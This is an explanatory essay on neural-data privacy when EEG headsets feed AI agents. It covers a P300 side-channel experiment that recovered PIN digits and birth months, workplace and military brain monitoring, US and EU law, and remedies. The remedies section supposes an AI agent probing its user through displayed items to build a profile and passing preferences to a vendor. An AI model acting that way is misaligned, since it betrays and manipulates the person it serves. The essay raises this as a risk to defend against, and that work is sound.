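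The researchers recorded 28 computer science students with a headset made for gaming. The students first counted how often a chosen digit appeared, which calibrated the decoder to each person's P300, a brain response to rare events that the person is waiting for. The P300 also tends to be larger for things that matter to the person individually. The software then flashed possible answers for a quarter of a second each, over about 90 seconds, and ranked them by the P300 response.

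| Private information | Possible answers | Correct first guess by chance | Correct first guess using EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit of a PIN | 10 | 10% | About 20% |
| A familiar face among strangers | 11 | 9% | About 20% |
| Month of birth | 12 | 8% | Almost 60% |

The software also picked the right home area first for about 30 per cent of people, but only after they were asked to count how often that area lit up on a map.

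The result for birth months is strong, but the one for PINs is much less certain. Twenty per cent of 28 people is five or six, and random guessing would get six or more right about 5 per cent of the time. The students had also memorised a random PIN for the experiment instead of using their own, and they knew they would have to enter its first digit at the end, which kept that digit in mind.

Martinovic and colleagues also calculated how much the rankings reduced uncertainty about the answers. Their best decoder reduced it by roughly 15 to 40 per cent, and the other two by 7 to 18 per cent. These figures are somewhat too high because the sample is small. With 28 people and ten possible answers, random rankings would appear to reduce the uncertainty by about 7 per cent on average, so the lowest results may be due to chance.

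An early attempt to identify people's banks from logos failed because the students recognised all the logos. Pictures of cash machines and bank cards worked better. The attacker therefore needs a list of possible answers in which only one stands out to the victim. The students also sat still, tried to relax and partly cooperated. *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* (Lange, Massart and colleagues, 2018) later confirmed that an attacker could recover part of a PIN from EEG. These experiments show that a cheap headset can leak private facts under favourable conditions, but they don't show that an app could secretly empty someone's bank account.

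### Consent at work and in the armed forces

Someone who uses a headset at home can stop wearing it if they dislike it, but at work the person asking them to wear it may also decide their pay and promotion. Even if wearing it is officially voluntary, refusing may look like having something to hide.

Employers already use brain sensors, mostly to detect tiredness. CalMatters reports that Hitachi's SmartCap headbands monitor the alertness of people in trucking and mining. It also reports that a Chinese power company has sent workers home or removed them from critical posts after warnings from sensors in their hats. It speculates that future technology could let managers use brain data in pay negotiations or against union organisers.

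#### Neurable

One sensor can move between these settings. The American company Neurable helped produce headphones that give wearers a focus score as they work. Wilkins reports in *Startup Says It Can Read Your Brain Signals* that Neurable now licenses its technology to other manufacturers, who can build it into headphones, hats, glasses and headbands while keeping "full control" over design and user experience. Neurable, the manufacturer, the agent's developer and an employer could then all help decide what happens to one person's readings. Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy* warns that employers who adopt such products may collect neural data without fully realising it.

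Neurable also has a $1.2 million project with the US Air Force. Sternstein (2026) reports in *AI-powered military neurotech* that the project will study whether the headphones can track service members' cognitive fitness, much as smartwatches have tracked physical fitness in the Space Force. The project's existence doesn't mean that the headphones can do this or that commanders will require them. But refusing is harder in the armed forces than in most jobs, because members can't simply resign and commanders can give orders. James Giordano, a former chief of neuroethics at Georgetown University Medical Center, warned that enforced use could become "a very dystopian basis for behavioral control".

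#### Should people in dangerous jobs have to wear a sensor?

The strongest argument for compulsory monitoring is that a driver who falls asleep in a 200-tonne mining truck can kill people who never agreed to that risk. Drivers are also poor judges of their own sleepiness and may hide it to avoid losing a shift. Drowsiness lasts long enough for a headband to average its readings over many seconds, and a warning is useful even if the cause of the tiredness is unknown.

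The first objection is false alarms. Suppose drivers are dangerously drowsy on 20 of 1,000 shifts, and a headband detects 90 per cent of these but gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. It would give 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so if every warning sent a driver home, 73 per cent of those sent home would be fit to work. A company could also use the headbands to blame drivers for tiredness caused by a 14-hour shift, and then keep the recordings to look for other things.

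Both arguments support a narrow system. The headband can warn the driver first, and the company can pay for any break and delete the EEG when the shift ends. The company should also have to show that the headband prevents more accidents than shorter shifts or a camera that watches the eyelids would. The arguments for monitoring don't easily apply to the accountant, whose worst mistakes the company can prevent with a confirmation screen.

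### What the law covers in late 2026

Most of the new laws protect a type of measurement, but an agent's user may care more about what is inferred from it. The table shows whether each law would cover a reading of confusion or attention, and whether it also covers signals from outside the brain.

| Law | Confusion or attention inferred from EEG | Heart rate and gaze | Does it protect the accountant at work? |
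|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058, in force since August 2024 | Unclear | Only if used to identify someone | No |
| California SB 1223, in force since January 2025 | Probably | Not as neural data | Yes |
| Connecticut SB 1295, mostly in force since July 2026 | Probably | Not as neural data | No |
| California AB 1883, in force from January 2027 | Yes, by banning collection of the EEG | Only if AI infers emotional states from them | Yes |
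| EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition | Only if the state counts as an emotion | On the same condition | Yes |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### The American states

Colorado requires companies to get consent before they process sensitive data, and a 2024 law added neural data to that category. But the law treats neural data as a kind of "biological data", which it defines as data that someone uses, or intends to use, "for identification purposes". An agent that reads EEG to detect confusion isn't trying to identify anyone, so a company could argue that the law doesn't apply. The legislature's finding that neural data always contains information that may identify a person supports the opposite reading. Under either reading, Colorado's privacy act excludes people acting as employees.

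California defines neural data as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system that is "not inferred from nonneural information". *SB 1223* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that without this exception any measurement of a person might count, because all human behaviour starts in the nervous system. The analysis classes EEG and near-infrared spectroscopy as neural, and pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate as nonneural. Heart rate is presumably nonneural too. An estimate that the accountant has stopped paying attention therefore gets extra protection if it comes from a headband that measures brain activity, but not if it comes from a webcam.

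California's law doesn't generally require a business to get people's consent before using their sensitive data, but it lets them tell the business to limit that use to what they would reasonably expect from the service.

Connecticut's definition is narrower still, covering only the central nervous system, according to Spivack and Victory's *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (2025). Montana covers both the central and peripheral nervous systems through a law originally written for genetic information, as Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025) explains. In June 2026, Vermont became the fifth state to protect neural data, with requirements for consent, risk assessments and limits on purpose, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). That law takes effect in 2028. Pluribus News reported that Delaware's legislature had passed a bill that the governor had not yet signed.

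Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* notes that other proposals differ on whether to include information derived from behaviour. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports that Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany, who study the ethics of neurotechnology, fear that laws aimed at raw recordings leave companies free to sell what they infer from the recordings, such as a person's mental health or political allegiance.

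California's AB 1883, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, is the law that matters most for supervising AI agents at work. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) reports that the law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data or infer their emotional states. The law defines these tools broadly, so an employer's agent that reads an employee's EEG headset would probably count. Hunton lists exceptions for safety and for some federal and defence work, but none for employees who consent. The penalty is at most 500 dollars per violation, which may not deter a large company.

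An employer could apparently still legally use cameras to estimate attention from gaze, because gaze is not neural data and attention is not usually considered an emotion. Researchers disagree, however, about whether confusion is an emotion or a cognitive state, and its classification may now determine whether an employer's tool for detecting it is legal.

#### Federal and international rules

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive handling of neural data, as it can with other data. The MIND Act, which senators proposed in 2025, would mainly direct the commission to study the subject and recommend rules. It was still awaiting action in April 2026, according to Machine Herald's *Neural Data Privacy Bills Sweep Across US States*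 (2026), which is machine-written and so a weak source.

UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using brain data to monitor employees' productivity. Drafts also covered eye movements and other body data when software uses them to infer mental states. That scope suits AI agents better than most state laws' definitions do. But the recommendation doesn't bind governments or companies.

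In the European Union, the GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, including heart rate, gaze and inferences such as "confused". It gives extra protection to health data, and to biometric data used to identify people, but it doesn't list brain data as a separate category. Consent must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually give it freely to an employer. A company may rely on another legal ground, but it must then show that the processing is necessary for its purpose.

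The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Its definition of biometric data includes physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics, so the ban can cover pulse sensors and cameras as well as headsets. The act's introductory text lists surprise and satisfaction as emotions, but not confusion or attention. It excludes fatigue, for example in systems that detect tired pilots and drivers. A fatigue headband is therefore probably legal, but a mood score for office workers probably isn't. The status of an error decoder is less clear, because its developer would call the result "error perception" but a regulator might call it surprise.

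### Would the proposed remedies work?

The most useful technical measure is to process the EEG on the headset or the user's computer and give the agent only a flag, such as "possible error noticed". The software can then delete the recording within seconds. A yes-or-no flag contains at most one bit, whereas the raw recording could later be analysed with decoders that don't exist yet. Processing the EEG locally would also block the 2012 attack in its original form, because the app would never receive the EEG.

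An agent that chooses what to display and receives a flag for each item can still probe the user, collecting flags until it has a profile. Sending one flag for a whole task, without a timestamp, would make this much harder, but the agent would no longer know which step to reconsider. A compromise is to send immediate flags only for steps such as deletions and payments, cap how many the agent receives, and stop it from storing them after the task. The user should also be able to see each flag beside the item that triggered it.

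A physical off switch with a visible light is easy to understand and works even if the software can't be trusted. At work, however, using the switch can itself reveal something about the accountant, for example if a manager can see that she turns the headset off every afternoon. The employer shouldn't receive a record of when the headset was off, and the agent has to work properly without the signal.

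Deletion needs to cover more than the recording. Labels, the personal decoder and any profile built from repeated probes can all reveal something after the EEG is gone. If a company has already trained a shared model on the data, deleting the file doesn't undo that training, and retraining without one person may be expensive. Consent to training should therefore be separate from consent to live use, and off by default. Chen and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which each device trains on its own recordings and sends only changes to the model. People still contribute to the model this way, so developers still need their permission.

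Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy, in which AI models that interpret brain signals would have fiduciary duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Like a doctor or lawyer, the models would have to act for the user's benefit. The researchers argue that developers can build these duties into the system through a "guardian model" and suitable training, supported by legislation and outside oversight.

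Requiring the agent to be loyal to its user addresses probing better than a consent form does. The agent would be allowed to test whether a notification distracts the accountant, but not to test which price increase they would tolerate and pass the answer to a software vendor. The accountant wouldn't have to foresee every misuse.

The difficulty is deciding whom the agent serves when an employer pays for it. If the company asks which accountants approve payments while tired, confidentiality requires the agent to refuse, even though the company has a legitimate interest in preventing errors. A guardian model could also misjudge the user's interests, and its decisions would be as hard for users to check as the original readings. Since nobody can sue a model, the law would need to place the duty on the companies that build and deploy the system. Employers would also need to accept that the agent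 they bought will withhold some readings from them.
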